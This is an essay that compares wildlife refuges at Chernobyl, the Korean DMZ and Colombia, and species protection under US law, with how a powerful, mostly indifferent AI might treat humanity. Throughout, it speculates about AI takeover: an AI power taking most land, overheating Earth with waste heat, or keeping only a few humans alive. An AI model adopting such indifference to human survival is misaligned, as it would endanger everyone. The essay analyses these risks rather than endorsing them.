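Over the long run, ordinary human activity seems to have been worse for large mammals around Chernobyl than the accident was. Their numbers rose after people left, despite the contamination and the abandoned roads and buildings. There is no count from before 1986, so the size of the increase is somewhat uncertain. The conclusion also applies only to populations, since the accident might have been much more dangerous than living near farmers for an individual moose close to the reactor in 1986.

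The zone is nevertheless a poor model of life near an indifferent power. Its animals did well because people had mostly stopped using the land, whereas an indifferent power could still be using every hectare.

The rest of Polissia is somewhat closer to the case of a stronger party that stays, because people still log forests, graze livestock, mine amber illegally and hunt there. Moose, roe deer and boar are still fairly widespread at many of the camera sites there, but lynx and red deer are much less so. People aren't purely indifferent to these animals either, since they hunt some and protect others by law.

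An AI power that left a region alone could give people there the kind of opportunity wolves had at Chernobyl, even if it didn't care about them. People left Chernobyl because they feared radiation, and soldiers keep out of most of the Korean Demilitarized Zone because of landmines and the opposing army.

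## Wildlife refuges created by armed standoff

Until the Korean War, farmers grew rice in much of what is now the Korean Demilitarized Zone (DMZ). Under the 1953 armistice, both armies pulled back two kilometers from a ceasefire line, the Military Demarcation Line, leaving a strip about 4 km wide and 250 km long. Hardly anyone has farmed there since. The strip has become a famous refuge, an area where wildlife does better than in the surrounding land because people stay out or are kept out.

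The Korean Demilitarized Zone is closed to people because of two armies, not because of radiation as at Chernobyl. Its western end is only about 50 km from Seoul, and Koreans would probably have built on much of the zone by now if the armies had not been there.

### How two armies keep the strip empty

Each army stops the other side from using the land. A South Korean company building a factory there would put its workers within range of North Korean guns, and neither government could send in troops to secure the site without risking a war. A farmer who tried to move in would face fences, soldiers and mines.

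South Korea's military listed 786 mined sites in the DMZ in 2020, containing about 380,000 mines, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2023*. The sites cover only about 10 square kilometers, or roughly 2% of the southern half of the strip. But rain can wash mines downhill, and few people would farm land that might contain them.

Nobody did any of this for the animals. The two armies treat a deer in the strip as a bystander and mostly ignore it.

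South of the DMZ is the Civilian Control Zone, a restricted belt where the army allows some farming and travel. *The Ecological Values of the Korean Demilitarized Zone(DMZ)* (Cho, 2019) describes the control zone's ecosystems as similar to those of the DMZ. People often treat the two as one place. In *How the Korean DMZ Turned Into a Wildlife Sanctuary* (Doorduin, 2026), Seung-ho Kim, who directs the DMZ Ecology Research Institute and takes volunteers into the control zone every week, says the small waterways of its rice paddies are home to the most endangered species. Farmers there use traditional methods and leave more weeds than farmers elsewhere.

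Red-crowned cranes, which nest along Russia's Amur River, spend the winter in the control zone at Cheorwon, according to *Off-limits for 70 years, S. Korea's border now a crane sanctuary*, a Korea Herald story. They feed in the harvested rice fields, so they benefit from the presence of a few farmers as well as the absence of other people.

Some of the protection is deliberate. Dasom Lee of the environmental group Green Korea United credits both environmental law and military restrictions with preserving the control zone. Her group used its own field surveys to win protected status for 70,000 hectares near the DMZ.

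### Fires, patrols and mines inside the strip

In 2001, a plan to rebuild a railway across the DMZ near Paju gave botanists a rare chance to survey plants inside it. Cho reports that half the area was young oak woods with a very simple structure, and the other half was tall grass on abandoned rice paddies. Military activity often starts fires, which stop the woods from maturing. Soldiers set some of these fires on purpose. Park, Lee and Oh (2012), in *Insects Diversity by Habitat Types in Middle Inland of DMZ, Korea*, describe grassland kept open by burning so that guards can see across it.

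*Proposal of a Non-Invasive Research Approach* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes natural forests that people have left undisturbed for more than 70 years. Cho's description is more convincing because it draws on a survey inside the strip. According to Won's *Wildlife and Habitat Conservation of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ)*, forest covers about 75% of the whole DMZ and grassland 20%, so the burned and open part is large.

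Fires kill nestlings and other animals that can't escape. They also maintain the grassland and marshy old paddies that some species need, much as shelling at Fort Bragg maintains the meadows where a rare butterfly lives. Cho considers these habitats unusual enough to support a bid for World Heritage status.

The area isn't quiet, either. A reporter who went out with Seung-ho Kim for Michigan Public's *In Korean DMZ, Wildlife Thrives. Some Conservationists Worry Peace Could Disrupt It* (2019) heard bursts of gunfire from a military drill. Mines presumably kill some deer and boar, as they killed wild horses at Chernobyl, but researchers can't walk through the minefields to count the carcasses.

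Another drawback is that the DMZ is narrow and fenced, so it suits cranes and small deer better than big predators. Wolves tracked at Chernobyl had home ranges averaging 255 square kilometers. In a strip 4 km wide, one such range would take up about 64 km of the length, and the fences along the edges would make it hard for large animals to use land on either side.

### What the species counts measure

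The two most common species counts for the DMZ seem to conflict, though both come from South Korea's National Institute of Ecology. Doorduin gives nearly 6,200 species, including 38% of the country's endangered species. Kim and colleagues give 4,315 species on 1.13% of the country's land.

The exact numbers behind the higher figure are 6,168 species and 102 of 267 endangered species, according to Google Arts & Culture's *National Institute of Ecology Special Exhibition, 'DMZ Eco Story'*. That page lists them as living in the DMZ, but Google Arts & Culture's *Animals Living in the DMZ* also includes the surrounding areas. The exhibition gives the area of the DMZ as 419 square kilometers and the surrounding area as 1,557, together nearly 2% of South Korea. The lower count covers 1.13% of the country, or about 1,130 square kilometers. A larger area is likely to have more species, but the two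 counts may also differ in their dates and in the groups of organisms they include.

Sources differ even on the size of the DMZ. Won gives 907 square kilometers, split almost evenly between North and South, so the exhibition's figure of 419 probably refers to the southern half.

Other counts cover different areas or groups. Smithsonian Magazine gives an older official total of 5,097 species. *Vascular flora near the iron fences in South Korea's demilitarized zone* (Bak, Jung and colleagues, 2023) lists the plants botanists recorded along the fences. Park and colleagues did get inside the central part of the DMZ, where they looked for insects at eight sites over five days in September 2009.

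| Count | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 6,168 species | The DMZ and its surroundings, nearly 2% of South Korea | Google Arts & Culture |
| 5,097 species | An older official count for the DMZ area | Smithsonian Magazine |
| 4,315 species | The DMZ and the restricted land near it, 1.13% of South Korea | Kim and colleagues |
| 1,864 plant species | The DMZ and the Civilian Control Zone | Cho |
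| 1,051 kinds of plant, including subspecies and varieties | Land along the DMZ's southern fences | Bak and colleagues |
| 128 insect species | Eight sites inside the DMZ, over five days | Park and colleagues |

The 4,315 species are 16.5% of those known in South Korea, on 1.13% of its land, but this isn't evidence that the area is unusually rich. Common species live nearly everywhere, so almost any large piece of a country has a much larger share of its species than of its land. With the usual slope of 0.25, the species–area formula predicts that 1.13% of the land would have 0.0113^0.25, or about 33%, of the country's species, which is twice the recorded share. The formula is rough, though, and surveyors have surely missed many species.

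The figure for endangered species is more impressive. Under the formula, an area of nearly 2% would have a little over a third of all species, which is close to the 38% on the list. But endangered species tend to live in fewer places than common ones, so an ordinary area of that size should have a smaller share of them.

### Why a species list is not a population count

A species list shows that someone found each species at least once, but not how many of each there are or whether their numbers are rising. The list also grows as people search more, so the increase in the official total from 5,097 to 6,168 may be due more to extra surveys than to any recovery.

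Kim and colleagues report that surveyors found 16 mammal species along one trail in the control zone in 2022, when they could visit in two or three seasons. In 2024, tension between the Koreas limited them to a single spring visit, and they found 13. The count probably fell because the surveyors had less time to look, not because three species had vanished in two years.

Even when the army lets surveyors in, soldiers go with them and limit where they walk and for how long. Because of these limits, Kim and colleagues collected six spider webs beside the trail and tested them for DNA, since webs catch bits of hair and skin. They identified 13 vertebrate species, including wild boar and the long-tailed goral, a rare relative of goats. Cattle left more DNA than any wild animal.

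The webs also cast doubt on the field survey's record of the leopard cat, an endangered species that surveyors usually identify by its droppings and footprints. A web near the supposed leopard cat droppings contained DNA from house cats and none from leopard cats. Kim and colleagues think the surveyors mistook house cat droppings for those of a leopard cat.

Most research takes place in the control zone. The National Institute of Ecology has automatic cameras inside the DMZ, but they have mainly provided glimpses of the animals there. Park and colleagues noted in 2012 that earlier surveys described as studies of the DMZ had covered the control zone instead.

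The DMZ also has no matched comparison area. At Chernobyl, researchers could compare animal tracks with those in four uncontaminated reserves, but similar areas would be hard to find for a strip that runs from wetlands in the west to mountains in the east. South Korea also replanted much of its forest after the war, so some forest animals may have done better outside the strip too. The DMZ very likely has more wildlife than it would if farms and suburbs covered it, but nobody can say how much more.

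### Mines in the north, new boundaries in the south

In 2024, after Kim Jong-un redefined the two Koreas as hostile states, North Korean troops began clearing land and building fences, barriers and roads along the Military Demarcation Line. By August 2026 they had finished about 90% of the clearing, according to *North Korea's border fortification raises questions over DMZ buffer role* (Bahk, 2026). The fences and minefields were 30 to 60% complete, and South Korea's military expects the project to finish around 2028.

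The Korea Times' *N. Korea likely planted 960,000 land mines along inter-Korean border since 2024* (2026) reports that the South Korean military also estimates that the North has laid 960,000 mines since 2024. That is about two and a half times the South's 2020 estimate for the DMZ. Lowy Institute's *Almost a million extra mines on the DMZ* argues that the North is turning the old buffer into a hardened frontier between two separate states, rather than preparing to attack.

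The cleared strips are lost habitat for wildlife, and long fences could separate animals in the north of the DMZ from those in the south. But the new mines may keep people out of the remaining forest for decades. The net effect is hard to judge because the estimates come from soldiers monitoring other soldiers, and none includes a count of animals.

South Korea is shrinking its restricted belt, mainly because the army needs less land. On June 17, 2026, the defense ministry said it would move the Civilian Control Line, the southern limit of the control zone, from an average of 8 km from the demarcation line to an average of 6 km. The line will move in stages from 2027, narrowing the control zone from about 6 km to about 4, since the DMZ takes up the first 2 km. Rules will loosen on about 270 square kilometers, and the ministry also plans to lift restrictions on about 450 square kilometers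 of other military protection zones. Officials attribute the plan to a shortage of conscripts and improvements in weapons (Bahk 2026, *Defense ministry to redraw Civilian Control Line near inter-Korean border*).

The government's own news site covered the story in Kang (2026), *Narrower Civilian Control Line to help develop surrounding areas*. The ministry hasn't disclosed which places it will open, because it fears property speculation, so it's impossible to tell yet how much of the land has legal protection or which wetlands are at risk. Lowy Institute's *DMZ changes put birds on a trip wire* warns that the ecological damage will reach far beyond the peninsula. Cranes that breed in Russia, for example, could lose winter feeding grounds even without any new buildings, if farmers began to manage the weedy paddies like those in the rest of the country.

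### Colombia, Sierra Leone and Rhodesia

A refuge of this kind in Colombia has already ended. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla group, fought the state for about half a century. It kept some forests standing as cover, and the danger often kept ranchers and road builders away. The FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016 and disarmed the next year. The government was slow to take control of the land the group left.

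*Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*, by Daskin and Pringle, reports that fires in formerly rebel-held protected areas increased by 600% between 2017 and 2018. That is probably a little too high, because Armenteras, Schneider and Dávalos (2019), who studied the fires, reported a sixfold increase, which is a rise of 500%. They also estimated that a given patch of forest inside the parks was 52% more likely to be lost in 2018. A comparison of so few years could partly reflect the weather, but the timing fits the explanation that people moved in once the guerrillas had gone.

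Christiansen and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear average effect of conflict on forest loss in Colombia. We would expect this if armed groups cleared some forests and guarded others. A forest that one group firmly controlled may also have seen so little fighting that it would count as peaceful in the conflict data.

Sierra Leone's civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002. *War and deforestation in Sierra Leone* (Burgess, Miguel and Stanton, 2015) compared satellite images from 1990 and 2000 with records of where rebels had bases and fought. Areas with more conflict lost less forest. Farmers and loggers probably avoided these areas, although rebels may also have chosen remote places where few people would have cut down trees anyway.

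Trees are an imperfect guide to animals, since hungry fighters can empty a forest of game without felling a tree. Elephants in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, reportedly benefited from the Bush War of the 1970s because fewer people hunted in areas with guerrillas. The gain can't have been enormous, because elephant populations seldom grow through breeding by more than about 7% a year, or about 60% over the seven years of heaviest fighting.

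These cases are exceptions to the general pattern, in which war harms wildlife.

### What these refuges have in common

In all four countries, the land was too dangerous for the people who would otherwise have used it. The more valuable the land, the more danger it takes to keep people out. Even a small risk of ambush may put off a logger who has other forests, whereas it takes minefields and two armies to keep developers off land near Seoul. When the danger falls, or an army decides it can manage with a narrower belt, people start using the land again.

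Neither side had won. A victor could have cleared the mines, sent in settlers and taxed them. To protect wildlife, a stalemate also has to keep both sides out, or at least keep them from living off the land. Soldiers along the DMZ get their food elsewhere, whereas the fighters at Gorongosa ate the animals.

The danger also has to affect animals less than people. A mine can kill a deer as easily as it can kill a farmer, but only people avoid a whole meadow because it might be mined. A few deer die, and the rest keep grazing and breeding there. The fear of mines therefore protects far more animals than the mines kill. Fear of radiation has had a similar effect at Chernobyl.

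People living between two hostile AI powers might find the same kind of shelter, but only on land that was more dangerous for machines than for humans. An ordinary minefield would probably be more dangerous for humans, because an AI power could send in a hundred cheap machines and accept losing ten, while no village could accept losing a tenth of its children.

### When the standoff ends

Even a short pause in fighting can end the protection, as each ceasefire did around Quiçama in Angola. In Colombia the fires spread within about two years of the peace agreement.

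Peace doesn't seem close in Korea. South Korean officials told parliament in 2026 that they were frustrated by the lack of progress in making the DMZ a "peace zone" (Bosack 2026, *Why Seoul still hasn’t succeeded in turning the DMZ*). But the refuge could also shrink without peace, because North Korea is clearing part of it to strengthen the border.

If the two Koreas reunited, the law would keep the DMZ as a nature reserve for only two years. Cho expects that the rice paddies and villages would then return unless the government had arranged longer protection. He suggests designating the strip as a national park or other protected area, and running new roads and railways through tunnels or over bridges. He also wants the authorities to discuss leaving the mines and barbed wire in place.

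## Deliberate protection and its price

If a national park ever replaced the minefields along the Korean border, the cranes there would depend on people wanting them to survive, as much wildlife elsewhere already does. Most people give animals some weight in their decisions, though usually not much, so the history of how people treat wildlife also shows how a powerful party behaves when it is mostly indifferent but cares a little.

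### How much people set aside

Protected and conserved areas covered 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4% of the ocean in 2024, according to the *Protected Planet Report 2024* from the UN Environment Programme and the IUCN. Nearly all governments have agreed to aim for 30% of each by 2030.

The figure for protected land makes people look more generous than they are. Jones, Venter and colleagues (2018) found that about a third of protected land was under intense pressure from human activity such as roads, farms and towns. *High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009) studied 147 countries and found that protected land was typically higher, steeper and farther from cities than other land. Much of it would probably have stayed wild without legal protection.

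Spending is a better measure of concern, because people could have used the money for something else. *Financing Nature* (Deutz, Heal and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019, or about 0.15% of world output. It put the cost of halting the decline of nature at $722 billion to $967 billion a year, at least five times as much. Governments meanwhile paid farmers, loggers and fishing fleets $274 billion to $542 billion in subsidies that damaged nature.

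The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* gives a newer figure of about $220 billion for 2023, or 0.2% of world output. It counts a wider range of work, including some on farmland, so the higher figure doesn't show that spending on wildlife has risen by half. By either estimate, people spend roughly one dollar in every 500 to 700 of world output on conserving nature.

### What a fifth of a percent buys

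Even that small share seems to have prevented most of the bird and mammal extinctions that would otherwise have happened recently. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021) asked experts on the most endangered birds and mammals how likely each species was to have died out since 1993 if nobody had tried to save it. They concluded that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 extinctions, while about 15 species had died out or probably had. Without conservation, roughly three to four times as many species would have died out.

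These are expert judgments about something that didn't happen, and the experts often work in conservation themselves. But some cases leave little doubt. By 1987 only 27 California condors were left, all in captivity, and several hundred are alive today.

This is the best evidence in the wildlife record for Christiano's argument that an AI with a very weak preference for human survival might let people live. Condors still exist even though people care about them far less than about cheap food or electricity.

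The argument has a weakness, though. Even a cheap rescue happens only if somebody notices the species and decides to pay, and people leave many cheap rescues undone. McCarthy, Donald and colleagues (2012) estimated that reducing the extinction risk of every known threatened species would cost $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion a year, not counting the much larger cost of protecting important sites. That was less than a hundredth of one percent of world output, yet for birds, the group they studied most closely, donors and governments were paying only about 12% of what was needed.

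People can also save a species by preserving only a few of its members. The condor survived because biologists caught every remaining wild bird. An AI power that cared only slightly about humanity could similarly be satisfied with keeping a small number of humans alive, in conditions they wouldn't have chosen.

### A dam stopped for a three-inch fish

The Tellico Dam in Tennessee comes close to Hawking's example, with a fish in place of the ants. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development agency, began building it on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 the zoologist David Etnier found an unfamiliar fish there, the snail darter, and Congress passed the Endangered Species Act a few months later. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the interior secretary determined when the dam was nearly complete that the fish apparently lived only in the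 stretch of river the reservoir would flood.

Section 7 of the act requires federal agencies to make sure their projects don't jeopardize a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. TVA argued that this couldn't apply to a dam so close to completion, especially since Congress had kept voting money for it. In *TVA v. Hill*, decided on June 15, 1978, the Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. The majority found no exception in the law for projects already under way, and concluded that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost", in the words of a summary on the legal website Justia. The majority declined to weigh the fish against the millions of dollars TVA had already spent because they thought that was Congress's job.

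Congress responded later that year by creating a committee of senior officials who could exempt a project from the act. The committee considered Tellico and unanimously refused to exempt it. One member, President Carter's chief economist Charles Schultze, pointed out that although the dam was 95% complete, its benefits didn't justify the cost of finishing it. Senator Howard Baker and other Tennessee lawmakers then got Congress to attach an exemption to a spending bill, which Carter signed in 1979 (Yale Scientific, *little fish big dam*, 2025). TVA began filling the reservoir that November.

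Schultze estimated that sparing the fish would have saved the country money, but the dam went ahead anyway. TVA and the Tennessee politicians who supported the dam had a lot to lose if the project failed. Even when protection costs a society little, the people who would have to give something up may be unwilling to do it.

People also opposed the dam for reasons unrelated to the fish. Farmers were losing their land to the project, and the reservoir would cover the sites of old Cherokee towns. Without these opponents, the case for protecting a small fish might not have reached the Supreme Court.

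The snail darter survived the flooding of its river. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, and they later discovered more populations elsewhere. The government reclassified the species from endangered to threatened, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter*, and took it off the list of threatened and endangered species in 2022.

The snail darter may never have been a separate species. *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* (2025) combined several kinds of evidence and identified it as a population of the stargazing darter, a fish described in 1886. If so, the dam threatened a local population rather than a whole species. That might not have changed the case, because the act can also protect subspecies and distinct populations, as Legal Planet's *what is a species* (2025) points out.

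### Killing without meaning to

The snail darter case concerned the government's own projects. The Endangered Species Act's main limit on everyone else is section 9, which makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal. The act defines "take" as "to harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture, or collect", or to attempt any of these.

Most of those verbs describe what a hunter or trapper does on purpose, but "harm" might also cover a logger who fells the tree an owl nests in. From 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service defined "harm" to include some destruction of habitat. Its 1981 definition covered significant changes to habitat that actually killed or injured wildlife by disrupting essential behavior such as breeding, feeding or sheltering. Clearing land where an endangered species might live did not by itself count as harm.

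Landowners and logging interests challenged the definition in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995) and lost, again by six votes to three. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought a take had to be an act aimed at a particular animal, so accidental, indirect injury didn't count. In effect, the two sides disagreed about whether the law should restrain indifference, or only hostility and use.

Much of the dispute is about permits. Since 1982, section 10 of the act has let people apply for a permit when their otherwise lawful work will kill or injure protected animals. They must submit a plan to limit and make up for the harm, and the government must find that the project won't appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery. The *Sweet Home* majority took the permits as a sign that Congress meant to cover unintended harm, since nobody would need one if only deliberate attacks were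 illegal. The Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), issued by the agencies that enforce the act, argues that Congress wrote the permits for other cases, not for land use. Its example is a crew that fishes for a common species and inevitably catches an endangered one too.

The agencies proposed to drop the definition in April 2025 and received about 358,000 comments. Their final rule took effect on September 14, 2026. They relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The court had upheld the old definition under that practice in 1995, so the agencies argue that it found their reading permissible without deciding whether it was the best one.

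In guidance to his staff on the day the rule took effect, Brian Nesvik, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, wrote that cutting down a tree with bats in it is not a take "unless the tree is felled for the purpose of killing or capturing them." He said the same of a ship that accidentally hits a whale, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026). In ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026), Dan Ashe, who ran the service under President Obama, objects that this frees people from responsibility even for consequences they can easily predict.

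Hawking's engineer would not violate Nesvik's version of section 9 by flooding the anthill, even if he knew it held the last ants of an endangered species. Section 7 still applies to projects that the federal government carries out, pays for or approves. The Supreme Court based its snail darter ruling on section 7, so the new rule would not have changed that result.

Environmental groups and a coalition of 21 attorneys general have sued. On October 7 the Justice Department asked judges in four of the cases to rule in its favor without a trial (Fortozo, 2026, *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition*). The new reading still appeared to be in force in mid-November, when *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026) described habitat destruction as now permissible.

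Bittel, writing for an environmental group that opposes the change, credits habitat protection with part of the act's success. Only 32 of the roughly 1,700 species listed since 1973 have gone extinct. We can't tell from that record how much the old definition of harm contributed, because listing also brings money, hunting bans and the restrictions on federal projects.

### Fifty whales and a war

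Before 2026 the exemption committee had met only three times and granted two exemptions. In 1979 it exempted a dam in Wyoming that threatened whooping crane habitat. In 1992 it allowed logging in the forests of the northern spotted owl, but the agency that had asked for the exemption later withdrew its request.

On March 31, 2026, with the United States at war with Iran and fuel prices rising, the Endangered Species Committee exempted all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico from the Endangered Species Act. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that environmental lawsuits threatened the country's energy supply (Brown 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*). The act requires the committee to grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security, a clause nobody had used before. All six members voted yes and said the law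 left them no choice (E&E News, *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*).

The animal most at risk is the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. About 50 remain, so few that losing even one more could endanger the species. The government had asked oil companies to take modest precautions, such as slowing boats near the whales' habitat and keeping a safe distance from any whale a crew saw, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026). Andrew Bowman, head of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, said the act had not slowed oil production in the Gulf at all. Industry groups replied that repeated lawsuits could hold up important projects.

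If Bowman is right, war led the government to remove a protection that cost almost nothing, merely because it might one day get in the way. Farah (2026), in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, reports that in June a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the government's analysis of how Gulf drilling affects wildlife, because the exemption had made the case moot. It is too early to know whether the change will kill any whales, and companies can still slow down voluntarily.

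### The law of war

International law also limits what armies may do to nature. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty adopted in 1977 after the spraying of Vietnam's forests, bans methods of warfare that are intended or "may be expected" to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment." This rule is stricter than Nesvik's reading of American law because an army can break it without intending to harm nature.

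The rule allows a lot of damage, because it bans only harm that meets all three conditions, and the diplomats who drafted the treaty generally understood "long-term" to mean decades. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal there said that threshold would be hard to reach. The oil that Iraq released in 1991 might have reached it in the salt marshes, but Iraq had not joined the treaty at the time. Iraq still eventually paid about $5 billion for environmental damage, because the UN Security Council had held it liable for the losses caused by its illegal invasion.

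The United States has never ratified the protocol. The ban applies to wars between states, but many of the wars that emptied African parks were civil wars. Even a perfectly enforced ban would have done little for Gorongosa's buffalo, since militia shot them for meat. No international court is known to have convicted anyone of causing this kind of environmental damage in war.

### When the price goes up

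Protection does not always collapse under pressure, and Tellico and the Gulf are famous partly because they are unusual. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019) searched for every case since 1892 in which a government had shrunk, abolished or weakened a protected area, and found 3,749 in 73 countries. Governments had removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometers, slightly more than the area of Spain, and loosened the rules on another 1.7 million. About 62% of the cases were connected to industrial projects such as mines, oil wells and dams.

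Land that has lost protection entirely covers an area about the size of Spain, equal to only about 2% of the roughly 24 million square kilometers now protected worldwide. This is some evidence that even weak concern can last once people have written it into law. But because so much protected land is steep or remote, nobody has yet offered much money for most of it. Reversals may be rare more because demand for the land is low than because people are committed to protecting it.

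Concern can also weaken when different people take charge, even if protection becomes no more expensive. The rate at which American agencies add animals to the endangered and threatened lists has changed between administrations, faster than the animals' needs could have. The agencies added an average of about 54 a year during Obama's second term, about five a year during Trump's first term, and about 14 a year under Biden. By March 2026 they had added none since Trump returned to office.

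War doesn't end protection everywhere, though. Some rangers in Congo kept patrolling, and Ukraine banned hunting.

### Favorites

People spread their concern very unevenly. Guénard, Hughes and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,600 conservation projects that received nearly $2 billion over 25 years. About 83% of the money went to vertebrates, mostly mammals and birds, and less than 7% to invertebrates, which make up the great majority of animal species. Only about 6% of threatened species received any money, while 29% of it went to species that weren't threatened. The study didn't cover all government spending, but the pattern in the United States is similar. The Associated Press found that about half of the money spent on endangered species there in 2020 went to salmon and steelhead trout, which people like to catch and eat, while the Virginia fringed mountain snail got $100.

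The snail darter is a partial exception, since hardly anyone had heard of it before the lawsuit and it was no use to anglers. The lawsuit was possible because the Endangered Species Act protects obscure fish as well as bald eagles. A general rule can make concern depend less on an animal's appeal, although Congress set the rule aside in this case with a single spending bill.

Usefulness and affection both helped the animals that people chose to save, but neither would necessarily help humans. An AI power might have no use for people, and if it cared slightly about living things, it might prefer other species. Even if it were especially fond of humans, it might leave most of them unprotected, since people who love elephants have usually been content to keep some elephants.

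## How an AI power would differ from people clearing land

In all the cases so far, the stronger party was human. Unlike people, an AI power might not need food or air or fear landmines, and it might be able to talk to humans in a way that people can't talk to buffalo. Some of these differences would leave humans worse off than animals have been, and others would leave them better off.

### Air, water and climate

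People have destroyed a great deal of habitat, but they breathe the same air as deer and drink from rivers where fish spawn. When they pollute either badly enough, they get sick too, and governments usually act. Wildlife sometimes benefits by accident. Cities treat sewage mainly to protect people, but cleaner rivers may be why freshwater insects increased in the surveys that van Klink and colleagues pooled. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, largely because they feared skin cancer. Frogs and plankton get less ultraviolet light as a result.

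This protection has never been strong. It gave people a reason to keep the air breathable but not to keep elephants alive, since people can live without them.

Machines don't need oxygen or crops, and most would rust more slowly without oxygen. Data centers often use water for cooling, and chip factories need very pure water, but an AI power could purify what it needed and leave the rest polluted. It could therefore make the planet unlivable for humans without harming itself much, which people have never been able to do to other large mammals.

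Waste heat shows how this might happen. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, while people use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, so the heat from their machines hardly affects the global temperature. (Greenhouse gases warm the planet in a different way, by trapping heat.) An industrial expansion run by AI systems could change that. A planet sheds heat by radiating it into space, and its temperature rises roughly with the fourth root of the heat it has to shed:

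T₁/T₀ = (P₁/P₀)^(1/4)

P is the total heat and T is the temperature in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. The Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvins, or 15°C. Warming it by 20°C would take (308/288)^4, or about 1.31 times as much heat. The extra 31% is about 1,900 times the heat people's machines now give off. An industry that started at today's level and doubled its energy use every year would give off that much heat in about eleven years.

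The formula leaves out clouds, ice and water vapor, which would probably make the warming worse. It also applies only to energy that is new to the Earth's surface, such as nuclear power or sunlight collected in space and beamed down. Ordinary solar panels mostly use sunlight the ground would have absorbed anyway. At an average temperature of 35°C, much of the world would be deadly for anyone without cooling, but suitably designed computers could keep running.

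The best reply is that chips are harder to cool in hot air, so an AI power might limit its industry on Earth or move it into space. Paul Christiano's guess that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by only about a month also suggests that a little restraint would be enough. But a climate that suits computers may still be too hot for wheat, and an AI power with no concern for people would have no reason to keep it cool enough for wheat.

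An AI power's different needs would help humans in one respect. Farmers took the most fertile and best-watered land from animals because they wanted it for the same reasons the animals did. Solar panels do better in a desert than in Bangladesh, and mines have to go where the ore is. An AI power with modest needs could take the Sahara and leave most of the world's farmland alone. It might still want some populated places early on, because they already have ports and power lines. If it kept growing until solar panels covered the whole planet, as Ilya Sutskever imagined, its preference for deserts would only delay people's loss of their land.

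### What would keep machines out

At Chernobyl and along the Korean border, the danger kept people away while animals went on living there. For humans to have a similar refuge from an AI power, they would need a place with a danger that deterred machines but that people could live with.

Radiation is a poor candidate for keeping machines out of a place where people could live. A dose of 4 or 5 grays kills about half of the people who receive it without medical treatment. Ordinary electronics often survive ten times as much, and engineers can build chips that withstand far more. Extreme radiation does stop machines. In 1986 a West German robot broke down on the roof of the Chernobyl plant, and soldiers cleared the radioactive debris by hand. But many of them could work for only a minute or two, and nobody could have lived there.

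Some weapons do harm electronics more than people. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out circuits over a huge area without directly hurting anyone on the ground. But the pulse is over in an instant, and an AI power could shield its machines or send new ones. Radio jamming can last for years, but it doesn't stop a machine that navigates without radio signals.

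Mud, salt spray, steep slopes and thick forest wear machines out, but people have long lived with all of them. Farmers have worked New Guinea's highlands for thousands of years, in terrain so rough that much of it still has few roads. Machines can operate in such places, but the conditions make the land harder to use. People have often protected wildlife on land that few of them wanted. Similarly, if an AI power left humans any land, it would probably be land that wasn't worth the trouble of taking.

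Animals have also benefited from people's fear of dangers they can't see. Few farmers would want to plow any of the Korean Demilitarized Zone, even though known minefields cover only a little of it. An AI power could send cheap machines to find every mine and then build everywhere else, which would shrink the animals' refuge.

A rival AI power's weapons would probably deter machines better than anything in the landscape. If those weapons were accurate enough to hit only machines, people might live fairly safely on disputed ground, as cranes do in Korea. But people, unlike cranes, would also have to avoid looking useful to either side. Overall, people would probably have a harder time finding refuges than wildlife has.

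### Why people don't trade with ants

In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that a common explanation for why people don't trade with ants is wrong. The explanation is that ants have nothing to offer, and that people could simply take anything they did have. People often bring up ants in reply to the suggestion that a powerful AI might trade with humans instead of killing them.

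In an essay on the website of the research group AI Impacts, Grace lists many jobs that ants could do. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, or check for smoke inside a wall. Farmers have used ants against crop pests since about 400 AD. People can kill a colony and take its crumbs, but they can't force ants to do most of these jobs.

She also estimates the cost of the work. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, and she guesses that $5 would tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip an animal's carcass. If it removes 1.5 kilograms in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

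Ants would save little money in the cafeteria example, since a person might sweep the floor in fifteen minutes for about $9. Grace chose it as a job where ants have little advantage, and they would be a much better bargain working on the outside of a skyscraper. Her general point holds even if the prices are somewhat wrong.

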